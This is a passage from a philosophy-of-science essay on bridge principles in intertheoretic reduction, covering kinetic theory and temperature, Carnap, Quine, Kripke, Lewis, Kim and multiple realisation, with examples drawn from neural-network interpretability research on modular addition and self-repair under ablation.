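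Nagel suggested connecting the kinetic theory to laboratory measurements through properties such as viscosity, a gas's resistance to flowing. According to the theory, viscosity depends on how fast the molecules carry momentum from one layer of the gas to the next. A physicist can then calculate the molecular energy from measurements of viscosity and heat flow, and test whether it is proportional to temperature. Calculating the energy from the gas's pressure and volume would not provide this test, because comparing the result with a thermometer would only test the gas law again.

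Nagel granted that the energy could not be measured directly. This was out of date in 1961, and arguably Campbell's argument was out of date within months. In 1920 the German physicist Otto Stern boiled silver atoms off a hot wire in a vacuum, let them fly through slits in a rapidly rotating apparatus, and worked out their speed from how far the rotation displaced the silver deposit. They travelled at roughly 600 metres per second, about as fast as the kinetic theory predicted.

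R. C. Miller and Polykarp Kusch of Columbia University did this much more precisely in 1955. They heated a metal in an oven until some of it vaporised, and measured the oven's temperature with thermocouples. Atoms escaped through a slit into a vacuum, where they met a spinning cylinder with spiral grooves along its length. An atom could get through a groove only if it travelled the cylinder's length in the time the cylinder took to turn through the groove's angle of twist. Suppose the cylinder is 20 centimetres long, its grooves twist through 5 degrees, and it makes 25 turns a second. It turns through 5 degrees in 1/1,800 of a second, so it lets through atoms moving at about 360 metres per second. By changing the rate of spin and counting the atoms that arrive, an experimenter can plot how many atoms have each speed.

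The plot needs two corrections before it says anything about the gas in the oven. Fast atoms reach the slit more often than slow ones, and the grooves let through a wider band of speeds when the cylinder spins faster. With both biases included, the kinetic theory predicts that the count will peak at the speed *v* for which

½*mv*² = 2*kT*.

The calculation gives 376 metres per second for thallium at 870 kelvin and 630 for potassium at 466 kelvin. Miller and Kusch found peaks at 376 and 628. An experimenter can also run the calculation backwards to find Boltzmann's constant, taking the mass of each atom from chemistry and Avogadro's number, and its speed from the grooves. The thallium peak gives 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and the potassium peak gives 1.37 × 10⁻²³. Thallium atoms are five times as heavy as potassium atoms, and the thallium oven was 400 degrees hotter. If the bridge principle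 were false, there would be no reason for the two values of the constant to agree.

The test relies on other physics, in particular Maxwell's formula for how the speeds of molecules are spread around their average. But Miller and Kusch were testing that formula too, because they recorded the whole curve and could compare its shape with Maxwell's. More importantly, the way a thermocouple works doesn't guarantee that it will agree with a grooved cylinder, so either reading could have been different while the other stayed the same.

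The bridge ⟨*E*⟩ = (3/2)*kT*, which links temperature to mean kinetic energy, fails in some materials. The conduction electrons in copper, which carry current, behave in some ways like a gas. At room temperature, the bridge gives each a mean energy of about 0.04 electronvolts, but the actual figure is about 4 electronvolts, and cooling the copper almost to absolute zero hardly lowers it. Quantum mechanics explains why, and physicists now restrict the bridge to conditions in which quantum effects are negligible, as they are in ordinary gases. The encyclopedia entry *Reduction* calls the popular claim that temperature just is mean molecular kinetic energy "deeply problematic". Physicists learned from experiment that the simple bridge has exceptions, which would have been impossible if it were true by definition.

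### A hypothesis in one book and a definition in another

Nagel concluded that the bridge can be either a convention or a hypothesis, depending on how someone sets out the theory. If the bridge is the only connection between molecules and laboratory measurements, no one can test it, and it works as a definition. If the theory is already connected to viscosity and heat flow, the same sentence becomes a hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Nagel also suggested bridges may serve as hypotheses while scientists are still looking for a reduction, and may rest on evidence already gathered when philosophers analyse the reduction afterwards.

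The history of the kelvin, the scientific unit of temperature, shows that redefining a unit can change which statements are true by definition and which depend on measurement. Until 2019, the international system of units defined the kelvin by setting the temperature at which ice, liquid water and water vapour can exist together at exactly 273.16 kelvin. Laboratories had to measure Boltzmann's constant. The new definition, in force since May 2019, sets Boltzmann's constant at exactly 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Laboratories now have to measure the temperature at which the three forms of water coexist, so 273.16 is a measured value with a margin of error.

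The 2019 decision did not make the kinetic bridge analytic. It fixed the size of the unit, but whether the mean energy of a gas's molecules doubles when its absolute temperature does has the same answer in any unit. I think Nagel's point, taken more generally, is that authors can choose which sentence to present as the definition, but whichever they choose, some factual claim will remain for experimenters to check.

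### Carnap's reduction sentences

In *Testability and Meaning*, whose first part appeared in 1936, Carnap studied how fact and convention mix when scientists introduce a new term. He began by showing that an obvious definition of "soluble" fails. Under that definition, a thing is soluble in water if and only if it dissolves whenever someone puts it in water. Carnap's counterexample is a wooden match that was completely burnt without ever having been in water. In the logic he was using, "if it is in water, it dissolves" counts as true of anything that is never in water, so the match would count as soluble, which is absurd.

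He proposed a weaker sentence: if a thing is put in water, then it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. This gives a verdict on everything that anyone puts in water and no verdict on the match. Carnap called sentences of this type reduction sentences. In the general case they come in pairs:

Q₁ → (Q₂ → Q₃)

Q₄ → (Q₅ → ¬Q₃)

Q₃ is the new term, and "¬" means "not". Q₁ and Q₄ are test conditions, and Q₂ and Q₅ are possible results. The first sentence gives a test for applying the term, and the second a test for withholding it.

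The pair looks like a rule for using a word, but it also makes a claim about the world. Suppose some object had all four properties, Q₁, Q₂, Q₄ and Q₅. By the first sentence it would be Q₃, and by the second it would not be. That is impossible, so the pair implies that no such object exists:

¬(Q₁ ∧ Q₂ ∧ Q₄ ∧ Q₅),

where "∧" means "and". The new term has dropped out. What remains is a statement in the old vocabulary, and in general only experience can show whether it is true.

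For example, let Q₃ be "hotter than 100 °C", and suppose someone adopts two rules. If she puts a mercury thermometer against an object (Q₁) and the mercury passes the 100 mark (Q₂), the object is hotter than 100 °C. If she attaches a common type of thermocouple to the object, with its other end in melting ice (Q₄), and the voltage stays below 4 millivolts (Q₅), the object is not hotter than 100 °C. Accepting both rules commits her to saying that these two results never occur together. An object that produced both would prove her wrong, even if she had offered the rules only to explain what she meant by "hotter than 100 °C".

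With only one test, there is no factual content. The sentence about solubility uses the same condition for both verdicts, so the parallel derivation shows only that nothing in water both dissolves and fails to dissolve. Carnap therefore classed a single sentence of that kind as a convention. A second test adds factual content. His example is the strength of an electric current, which physicists can measure by the heat in the wire, the movement of a magnetic needle or the amount of silver that the current deposits from a solution. If they accept all these methods, they must also accept laws that relate the results, such as one relating the needle's movement to the amount of silver deposited.

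This explains why redefining "temperature" could not make the bridge principle true by definition. If the word had been new when the kinetic theory arrived, physicists could have introduced it with a single rule about molecules, and that rule would have had no factual content. But people had been using thermometers for well over a century, so a rule that tied "temperature" to molecular energy added a further test that might have conflicted with the existing ones.

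The match shows why Carnap wanted rules that leave room for further laws. Scientists could stipulate that it was soluble or that it was insoluble, but they might later have to retract the stipulation. Instead they add laws, such as the law that two bodies of the same substance are either both soluble or both insoluble. Other pieces of wood have failed to dissolve, so by this law the match was insoluble. The law is partly a discovery, because scientists tested it on things they could put in water, and partly a convention, because they then decided to apply it to things they could not.

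### Quine's objection

If one sentence can be partly fact and partly convention, perhaps nobody can sort sentences into the two kinds. Quine (1951) argued in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* that the belief in a fundamental division between truths grounded in meaning and truths grounded in fact was an ill-founded dogma. According to Sacramento State's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism by W.V. Quine*, he objected that philosophers explain "analytic" using notions that need explaining just as badly, such as meaning and self-contradiction. He was not complaining that the division is hard to apply.

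If Bohr's prediction about hydrogen's red line had failed, the failure would not have shown whether his energy levels or his bridge principle was wrong. Quine thought all testing is like this. Scientists can keep almost any sentence if they are willing to change enough others, and no sentence is permanently safe from revision. On Quine's view, no further fact determines which sentences are definitions. The demand that a bridge principle not be true by definition then seems to rest on a distinction that doesn't exist.

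Carnap replied by dividing a theory into a factual part and a part that gives meaning, an approach he developed in the 1950s and summarised in his 1966 book. For the two thermometers, the factual part is the claim that some property belongs to everything that passes the mercury test and to nothing that fails the thermocouple test. The part that gives meaning is the stipulation that, if there is such a property, "hotter than 100 °C" stands for one. Together they are equivalent to the original pair of rules. If something passes the mercury test but fails the thermocouple test, only the factual part is false.

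This method is neat, but its help is limited. It applies to a whole theory, so it does not show whether a particular bridge principle is analytic. Someone must also decide beforehand which terms are already understood. And Quine could still ask what calling the second part "analytic" adds to saying that scientists don't intend to give it up.

The requirement doesn't depend on winning this argument. Physicists in 1955 needed a way to measure temperature without using the speed of the atoms, a way to measure speed without using temperature, and the possibility that the results would conflict. In other words, they needed independent criteria on each side of the bridge. Quine can accept this requirement because it concerns what experimenters do and doesn't mention meaning. It also covers most of what made definitions objectionable. Suppose a laboratory defines "fear" as activity in a certain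 brain region. It can then announce that fear always accompanies activity in that region, in every species, without testing any animals. To have a finding, it needs some other way of telling when an animal is afraid.

Stating the requirement in terms of independence has a drawback, because independence comes in degrees. If two instruments share a calibration or rely on the same piece of theory, their agreement is weaker evidence. But scientists have to deal with that problem anyway.

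Rosaler (2013), in *Inter-Theory Relations in Physics*, treats reduction as a relation between two mathematical models of the same system and classes the maps between them as analytic rather than factual. This is partly right, since a physicist who represents a billiard ball by the mass-weighted average position of its atoms has chosen a quantity to calculate, and that choice is neither true nor false. But she also claims that the calculated point moves as the actual ball does, and that claim can be false. If "bridge principle" covers both the choice and the claim, the requirement that it not be true by definition still holds.

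### Could a perfect reasoner work out the bridge?

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* notes that philosophers have sometimes used "analytic", "necessary" and "a priori" interchangeably, but the terms differ in meaning. A truth is necessary if it could not have been otherwise, and a priori if people can know it without evidence from experience. A bridge principle that is not analytic might still be necessary, as Saul Kripke later argued for "water is H₂O". Around 2000, philosophers disputed whether such a principle might in some sense be a priori.

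In "Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap" (1999), Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker denied that scientists can deduce such bridge principles from microphysics and a grasp of the concepts. They argued that even a complete description of the particles in a lake would not be enough to establish what water is. People accept that water is H₂O partly because this gives a simpler overall theory than supposing that water and H₂O are two things that always occur together, and a preference for simplicity is not part of the meaning of "water".

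David Chalmers and Frank Jackson replied in "Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation" (2001). They imagined an ideal reasoner who knows all the physical facts, all the facts about conscious experience, her own place in the world, and that there is nothing else. If she has the concept of water, they claimed, she can work out that water is H₂O without further observation. She doesn't need an explicit definition, because having a concept consists partly in being able to say what it would apply to if the world were a certain way. Any preference she has for the simpler theory is a priori, because she already has all the evidence.

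Applied to temperature, the idea is that she could calculate what every thermometer does and how hot every object feels. She would see that molecular energy makes the mercury rise in a thermometer placed in a gas, and conclude that people had been measuring this energy.

Chalmers and Jackson thought an ideal reasoner could know a priori that if the world is a certain way in every detail, then the bridge holds. They were not claiming that the bridge itself is analytic in Nagel's sense, because the "if" clause already includes all the experimental results. Miller and Kusch had no such complete description of the world, so they had to build a spinning cylinder for their experiment. Block and Stalnaker give the more realistic picture of how scientists with incomplete evidence come to accept a bridge, though this doesn't refute a claim about ideal reasoners.

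The dispute matters more for psychological concepts. Chalmers and Jackson give their reasoner the facts about conscious experience because they thought she could not deduce them from physics. She could work out from the motions of particles that a gas is hot, but not that a person is in pain. If they are right, a bridge principle linking nerve-cell firing to pain would still be an extra assumption even for someone who knew every physical fact. Nagel had expected any link between physiology and headaches to hold "as a matter of sheer contingent fact". He thought this was true of explanations in every science, and saw no special mystery in it.

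## Does a bridge state an identity, and can it when many mechanisms do the same job?

Suppose neuroscientists find a pattern of brain activity, N, that occurs in people when and only when they are in pain. They could state this as the bridge principle that a person is in pain if and only if she is in state N. Philosophers usually write "C-fibres firing" for N. C-fibres are thin nerves that carry signals towards the spinal cord, so the example is physiologically inaccurate, but the argument doesn't depend on the details.

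Scientists could agree that this sentence is true and still disagree about what makes it true. On the correlation reading, it means only that pain and N occur together. On the law reading, a law of nature connects them, so if a surgeon produced N in a new patient, that patient would be in pain. On the identity reading, pain and N are the same state, which patients know by feeling it and neuroscientists by recording it.

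Identity is the strongest of these claims. If pain is N, neither can occur without the other, so the law and the correlation hold as well. But a law can hold without an identity. Metals that conduct heat well also conduct electricity well, and by the Wiedemann–Franz law, the ratio of the two conductivities at a given temperature is nearly the same for copper as for silver. Physicists can therefore calculate one conductivity from the other, but conducting heat is not the same thing as conducting electricity. The two are related because the same electrons carry both heat and charge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nagel wrote in 1970 that a bridge may state either that two terms stand for the same property or that a law connects the things they apply to.

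### Why Smart and Sklar preferred identity

The best-known case for identity comes from J. J. C. Smart's *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959). Smart took the idea from his colleague U. T. Place, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory*. He argued that nothing can be correlated with itself. A detective can correlate footprints with a burglar because they are two different things. Anyone who says that pain is correlated with N therefore grants that pain is something over and above N.

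A law would have the same consequence, and Smart thought it would also be a very odd law. He expected physicists to keep finding new fundamental laws, but ones that relate simple things, such as particles. A fundamental law about pain would relate an experience to an arrangement of billions of nerve cells, and nothing in the rest of science would explain why it held. Herbert Feigl had called sensations connected to the brain by such laws "nomological danglers", because they would hang from the network of scientific laws without being part of it. If pain is N, there is no such law to explain, just as we need no law to connect lightning with an electrical discharge in the clouds, because the lightning is the discharge.

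Lawrence Sklar made the same point about physics in 1967. He wrote that light waves are not correlated with electromagnetic waves, "for they are electromagnetic waves" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). On his view, identities established by experiment replace laws of correlation.

Identity also gives a simpler account of what pain does. Suppose that pain makes a cook drop a hot pan, and that N sends the signals that open her hand. If pain and N are one state, the drop has a single cause, whereas if they are two states joined by a law, either the drop has two separate causes or the pain contributes nothing to it.

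Smart admitted that part of his case was "largely a confession of faith". Experiments could show that pain depends on the brain and not on the heart, but he thought no experiment could decide between the identity theory and epiphenomenalism, the view that experiences are by-products of brain activity that cause nothing. He compared epiphenomenalism with the theory of Philip Gosse, a Victorian naturalist who held that the earth came into existence a few thousand years ago, complete with fossils. Gosse's theory fits all the evidence, but geologists reject it because it leaves millions of facts unexplained.

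Maxwell's equations gave the speed of light, but nobody can derive from a description of N that it should hurt. The case for identifying pain with N therefore has to rest mostly on a preference for the simpler theory.

Smart worried more about an objection he credited to Max Black: even if pain is a brain process, people must recognise it by some property, such as its hurting, and that property may not be physical. Smart replied that a report of an experience describes it only indirectly. Someone who reports a pain is saying roughly that something is going on in her like what goes on when a pin sticks into her. Her report doesn't specify whether this happens in the brain, the heart or an immaterial soul, so a peasant who has never heard of neurons can still report a brain process. Smart was not sure that the reply worked. It requires that people can tell two experiences are alike without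 being able to say in what respect.

### Kripke's objection

Smart held that the identity of pain with N is contingent, meaning it is true but might have been false. Saul Kripke argued in his 1970 lectures, later published as *Naming and Necessity*, that no identity of this kind can be contingent.

One of Smart's examples was that the Evening Star is the Morning Star. Kripke argued that if both expressions are simply names for Venus, the Evening Star could not exist without being the Morning Star, because Venus would then not be Venus. Astronomers had to discover the identity, but it could not have been false. Kripke called an expression a rigid designator if it picks out the same thing in every possible situation, and he held that "heat", "water" and "pain" are all rigid.

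Kripke argued that heat seems as if it might have turned out to be something other than molecular motion because people confuse heat with the sensation of heat. They can imagine a world in which something else makes them feel warm, but they misdescribe it as a world in which heat is something else.

It also seems that N might occur without pain, but here the explanation fails. Pain and the feeling of pain are the same thing, so the imaginer cannot have confused one with the other. Kripke concluded that unless the identity theorist can find another explanation of why N without pain seems possible, she has to accept that it is possible, and therefore that pain is not N.

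Smart had considered an objector who could imagine turning to stone and still having aches. He replied that he could equally imagine lightning not being an electrical discharge. Kripke's argument targets this comparison and shows that Smart needed to say more.

Physicalists have since offered the other explanation that Kripke asked for. People think about their own pain by having it, and about neurons through diagrams and recordings. These ways of thinking are so different that even a true identity would seem accidental. This answer is reasonable and stops Kripke's argument from being decisive, but it adds no evidence that pain is N. Kripke's argument still means that anyone who treats both "pain" and "N" as names must claim that N without pain is impossible, which is a much stronger claim than Smart thought he was making.

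### Lewis's argument

David Lewis escaped the objection by denying that "pain" is rigid. His paper "Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications" (1972) contains an argument that fits in three lines:

1. Pain is the state that occupies a certain causal role: injuries typically cause it, and it typically causes distress, crying out and attempts to make it stop.
2. In human beings, N occupies that role.
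3. Therefore, in human beings, pain is N.

The first premise is conceptual. Lewis thought that anyone who understands the word "pain" already knows it, at least tacitly. The role includes distress, which is also a mental state, so he proposed defining all the mental terms together. He would write everything people commonly believe about how mental states relate to one another, to stimuli and to behaviour as one long sentence. He would then replace each mental word with a variable, giving *T*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …), with *x*₁ in place of "pain" and *x*₂ in place of "distress". Other words, such as "injury" and "cry", would stay as they are. Pain is then the first member of whatever unique sequence of states makes the sentence true. The definition contains no mental words, so it isn't circular.

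The second premise is empirical. Neuroscientists have to find out which state injuries produce and what that state causes, and they might find that the state isn't N. The conclusion could be false for the same reason, so the bridge is not true by definition, even though one of its premises is.

In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, Lewis argued that bridges may follow from the reducing theory, given the definitions of the reduced theory's terms. Most philosophers of science had assumed that scientists must posit them as extra laws. A detective who knows only that one person broke the window and took the silver can call that person "the thief". When he learns that the gardener did both, he can conclude that the gardener is the thief without a further law linking thieves to gardeners.

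On this account "pain" works like "the winner of the lottery", which applies to whoever holds the winning ticket and might have applied to someone else. Pain is N but might have been another state, so Smart was right that the identity is contingent. Kripke's supporters will reject the first premise. If pain is essentially a feeling, then a state could have every cause and effect on Lewis's list without hurting, and it would not be pain. Lewis's argument is valid, so the dispute is about whether such a list captures what "pain" means. A list more plausibly captures what "memory" or "thirst" means than the way a burn feels.

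### Kim's functional reduction

Jaegwon Kim used a similar idea to criticise Nagel. Suppose psychologists have a law that pain causes distress, and neuroscientists have a law that neural state N causes neural state D. With the bridges "pain if and only if N" and "distress if and only if D", the psychological law follows, as Nagel required. Kim objected that this derivation takes the link between N and pain as a premise, although that link is what most needs explaining. People who want a reduction of pain want to know why N comes with pain and not with an itch, or with nothing at all.

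In Kim's alternative, which Esfeld and colleagues set out, a scientist first defines the higher-level property by what it does, then looks for the lower-level states that do it (its "realisers"), and finally explains how they do it. The definition of a gene, for example, includes passing on traits from parent to offspring and affecting features such as flower colour. The realisers are stretches of DNA, and molecular biologists explain how cells copy them and use them to make proteins. For pain, the scientist would explain how damaged skin causes N and how N makes the muscles pull the hand away. If being in pain is just being in a state that links the damage to the movement, then someone who knows how N links them also knows why a person in N is in pain.

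Esfeld and colleagues note that the second step of Kim's method still needs a bridge. Psychologists say that pain makes a person pull her hand away, while physiologists describe contracting muscle fibres. To recognise N as the realiser of pain, someone must accept that the contraction is the pulling away. They are right, but this bridge is far less contentious than the one between N and pain, so Kim's method still gains something.

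The first step, defining a mental state by what it does, is the harder problem. By 2005, in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, Kim himself had concluded that the felt quality of an experience cannot be defined this way. His final view was that functional reduction works for belief and desire but not for the way pain feels, which is roughly the point at which Kripke had objected.

### Many states for one job

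Lewis limits his second premise to human beings because other creatures might feel pain without being in N. Hilary Putnam argued in "Psychological Predicates" (1967) that anyone who identifies pain with a brain state must find a physical state shared by every creature in pain, including mammals, reptiles, octopuses and any intelligent aliens. Most of an octopus's roughly 500 million neurons are in its arms, and its last common ancestor with us lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a very simple brain. If octopuses feel pain, it seems unlikely that they do so by being in N. Putnam concluded that pain is a functional state, one that different creatures can realise in different ways. Philosophers call this multiple realisation.

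Suppose that N₁ does the job of pain in people, N₂ in octopuses and N₃ in some other animal. "Pain if and only if N₁" is then false. Nagel's followers could try a longer bridge:

pain if and only if N₁ or N₂ or N₃ or …

Jerry Fodor argued in "Special Sciences" (1974) that this is not a law, even if it is true. Laws connect kinds, which are groupings that a science generalises about because what scientists learn about some members carries over to the rest. N₁, N₂ and N₃ may each be a kind in neuroscience. But if all they have in common is that they do the job of pain, then "N₁ or N₂ or N₃" is not a neuroscientific kind, and a statement containing it is neither a law of neuroscience nor a law linking neuroscience to psychology.

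Fodor illustrated the point with two laws: sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrates, and friction produces heat. Joining them with "or" gives the true statement that either sunlight on green plants or friction produces either carbohydrates or heat. No scientist would count this as a third law, or expect to learn about one half by experimenting on the other.

His argument does not show that pains are non-physical. Fodor considered reading a bridge as the claim that every event of being in pain is identical to some physical event. Each pain could then be a neural event even though pains as a class match no single kind of neural event. This weaker view, token identity, keeps Smart's materialism but drops type identity, the claim that pain is the same kind of state as N. It also does not support Nagel's derivation, since laws are about kinds.

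### Three replies

To save the reduction of psychology, Fodor's opponents could accept "N₁ or N₂ or N₃" as a kind. Kim argued in 1992 that this would leave psychology without general laws, and he used jade as an example. Jewellers use the word for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in chemistry and structure, so a geologist who tests a thousand samples of jadeite learns nothing about how nephrite will behave. If pain is like jade, then experiments on people in pain give no reason to expect anything of an octopus in pain, and psychologists were wrong to treat pain as a single kind.

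Kim's argument depends on experimental results. In 2021 Robyn Crook injected octopuses with dilute acid and found that they avoided the chamber where they had received it. Injected octopuses that were given a local anaesthetic came to prefer the chamber where they got relief. Rats behave similarly. If such patterns recur across very different nervous systems, pain is a better kind than jade, and the differences between the mechanisms that realise it matter less than Kim supposed.

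The same result raises a doubt about multiple realisation. The anaesthetic, lidocaine, blocks sodium channels, which nerve cells in both rats and octopuses use to send signals, so the two animals share a mechanism at a fine enough scale. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that philosophers arrive at multiple realisation by describing pain very broadly and brains very finely. If pain and brains are both described broadly, the brain states of different species may turn out to be alike, and if both are described finely, an octopus's pain may not be quite the same psychological state as a person's.

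Lewis and Kim preferred to keep the type identities but restrict each one to a species or a kind of nervous system. "Pain-in-humans" is N₁, "pain-in-octopuses" is N₂, and scientists carry out a separate reduction for each. The bridge between temperature and mean kinetic energy is a good precedent from physics. It holds for ordinary gases and fails for the electrons in copper, but nobody concludes from this that temperature is irreducible.

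Esfeld and colleagues object that "pain-in-humans" is a hybrid. Psychologists cannot define it in their own vocabulary, because only neuroscience gives them a reason to divide pain this way. The separate reductions also fail to explain why people and octopuses behave alike when hurt, the pattern that made "pain" useful in the first place. Kim accepted the consequence and wrote that a property with many realisers has been reduced "eliminatively", meaning that scientists keep the word but should stop expecting it to name a kind. The temperature case is less damaging, because physicists have a more general account of temperature, in terms of energy and entropy, that covers both gases and electrons, while neuroscientists have no such account of pain.

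Esfeld and Christian Sachse proposed a way to keep both the general kind and the biconditional bridges. If N₁ and N₂ are physically different, they must differ somewhere in their effects, or there would be no reason to count them as two. Scientists can therefore divide pain into sub-types using psychological terms alone. Suppose N₁ makes an animal withdraw almost at once, while N₂ does so after a delay. "Fast-acting pain" and "slow-acting pain" are then both psychological descriptions, each with exactly one realiser. A biconditional bridge can connect each sub-type to its realiser, and "pain" remains the general term for what the sub-types share.

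Genetics offers a realistic case. Different DNA sequences can code for the same protein, but cells may build it faster from one sequence than another, and geneticists can describe that difference by its effects on the organism. The proposal works less well if two realisers differ only in ways that psychologists would never notice, such as the temperature at which they break down. Psychologists could still use the difference to define sub-types, but only because neuroscientists had told them to look for it. Esfeld and colleagues make a similar complaint about Lewis and Kim.

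### Two ways to add on a clock face

Neural networks allow a cleaner test, because researchers can specify a job exactly and then inspect the mechanism that does it. One such job is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a twelve-hour clock, where 8 + 6 = 2. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add modulo 59, so that sums start again from zero on reaching 59. Each of the 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions has one right answer, so the job is fully specified, whereas people can dispute what the role of pain is.

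Earlier researchers had found networks that seemed to place each number at an angle on a circle and add the angles. On a twelve-hour clock, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. The sum is 420, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of 2. Zhong and colleagues called this the Clock algorithm and reported a second one, the Pizza. A Pizza network takes the midpoint between the two numbers and doubles its angle. For 8 and 6, the midpoint is inside the circle at 210 degrees, and doubling that gives 420 again, so the answer is 2. For 1 and 1, the midpoint is at 30 degrees, on the same line through the centre as the midpoint of 8 and 6, and doubling gives 60 degrees, also 2. The method fails for opposite numbers such as 10 and 4, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. The networks compensated by using several circles with the numbers in different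 orders. A Pizza network answered 32.8 per cent of questions correctly with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three.

In a network that uses the Pizza algorithm, the score for the right answer should shrink as the two input numbers move apart, by a factor of |cos(θ/2)|, where θ is the angle between them, but in one that uses the Clock it should not. Zhong and colleagues compared a network that always gave its two inputs equal weight with one that learned how to weight them. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the first network's scores, circle by circle, and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent of the same variation. They also measured how much each network's score for the right answer depended on the distance between the numbers, on a scale from 0 (entirely) to 1 (not at all). The equal-weight network came out at 0.17 and the other at 0.85.

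This looked like a small case of multiple realisation, with two mechanisms doing the same job. Some writers on AI have concluded more generally that neural network computations are multiply realisable. Later work on modular addition has made the example much less clear. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that all the mechanisms reported so far are versions of one procedure. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies, for example, that if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In a trained network, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of nearby positions on one of the circles, and together the groups leave a single candidate.

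Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, denied that the Clock and Pizza networks differ in the way Zhong and colleagues had claimed. They downloaded trained networks from the 2023 study and examined all the neurons belonging to one circle together. If the Clock account were right, the inputs to those neurons should have traced a circle in one type of network and filled a disc in the other. The inputs filled a disc in both, and two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variation. The scores also depended on the distance between the two numbers in both types of network. The researchers concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. Only a network that received the two numbers side by side, without first adding their representations, produced a different shape. This was a doughnut-like surface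 in four dimensions, and the disc is a projection of it.

Not everyone has adopted this view. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) cites the work that unifies the Clock and the Pizza, but it also cites the two as evidence that one task can have several solutions. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the standard network as using the Clock. The differences measured in 2023 stand, but it is now in question whether they amount to two algorithms or two variants of one.

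Fodor's argument assumed that the realisers have only their job in common, which looked right for these networks in 2023 but now looks doubtful. Researchers found a shared description by studying groups of neurons instead of single neurons and weights, much as Bechtel and Mundale would have advised. This description does not give a bridge for every system that adds, because a printed table of all 3,481 answers does the same job without circles. The bridge holds for certain kinds of trained network, as Lewis's holds for human beings, and it has been tested only on modular addition.

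### Does another layer take over?

Multiple realisation can also occur within a single system over time. After a stroke, other parts of the brain may take over some of the work of the damaged part. If a person's pain were N₁ before a stroke and N₂ after it, even "pain-in-humans" would have more than one realiser.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, reported something similar in a language model with seven billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 prompts that each required it to complete a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays. For each prompt, they disabled one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, then measured the effect on the score of the word the model had favoured. They expected the score to fall by at least the layer's direct contribution to it, but it usually fell by less. In one example, a later attention layer (attention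 layers move information between positions in the text) contributed more after an earlier one was disabled. Some later layers of another type, which had been lowering the favoured word's score, also lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the model, the two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the loss.

The Hydra effect is named after the monster that grew new heads when Hercules cut one off. The name suggests that a substitute steps in, but the same numbers can appear without one if a later layer simply has less to cancel. Suppose a layer adds 10 points to a word's score and a later layer always cancels 70 per cent of whatever the first one adds, leaving a net contribution of 3 points. If researchers disable the first layer, the score falls by 3 rather than 10. The model appears to have repaired 70 per cent of the damage, although no component has taken over the missing work.

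Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the effect in several families of models. It was incomplete, varied a great deal between prompts, and had more than one mechanism behind it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most of what looks like repair is opposition of the kind in the arithmetic above, already present in the intact model. They reasoned that deleting a component cannot distinguish a substitute from a counterweight, because it gives only one data point, so they turned the signal down gradually instead. Their models judged statements true or false, and one or two neurons carried about half of the verdict. At a setting of +1, those neurons kept their normal values. At 0 they no longer distinguished true from false, and at −1 they took the values they would have had for the opposite statement.

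A substitute that switches on after a failure should do nothing at first and then respond, whereas a counterweight should change in proportion to the setting. Of 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 changed in proportion, and 52 of those 68 opposed the signal. Lines fitted to three settings also predicted the response at settings in between, typically to within 9 per cent of its range. This is good evidence against substitutes in that task. However, Ahmad and colleagues chose the components for their links to words such as "true" and "false", and the linear relationship holds only within the normal range of values.

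Other work suggests that some real substitution remains. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), researchers removed ten attention heads (parts of an attention layer) one after another from a small language model. Opposition to the missing signal fell almost to zero, as Ahmad and colleagues would expect, but the contribution from backup heads grew. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports that compensation in an image model depended on what the missing block had computed, not merely on the size of the disturbance. That rules out a general reaction to damage, but it fits both explanations, since a counterweight also responds to a particular signal.

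The difference matters a good deal for Lewis's definition. A backup head that starts doing the missing work is a second occupant of the role, so a bridge that names only the first occupant is false of the damaged model. A counterweight that relaxes never occupied the role, so the original bridge still holds.

A role can also have several occupants in an undamaged network. Researchers have written of "the" feature for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, in a language model that diagnoses it. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), this is shorthand for several internal representations with slightly different contents and roughly the same role. Lewis's phrase "the state that occupies the role" then picks out nothing, because more than one state occupies it. A one-way bridge from each representation to the concept can still help to explain a particular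 diagnosis. But if a researcher disables one representation and the model still diagnoses the disease, this does not show that the representation played no part in the original diagnosis.

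## How do neuroscientists link neural activity to perception and thought?

Vision scientists record from nerve cells and ask people what they see, and they need a premise to infer one kind of result from the other. In 1896 the German psychologist G. E. Müller listed several such premises, which he called psychophysical axioms. One was that similar sensations go with similar processes in the brain, and vice versa. Nobody could record from single brain cells at the time, so psychologists used the axioms to infer what the brain must be like from people's reports.

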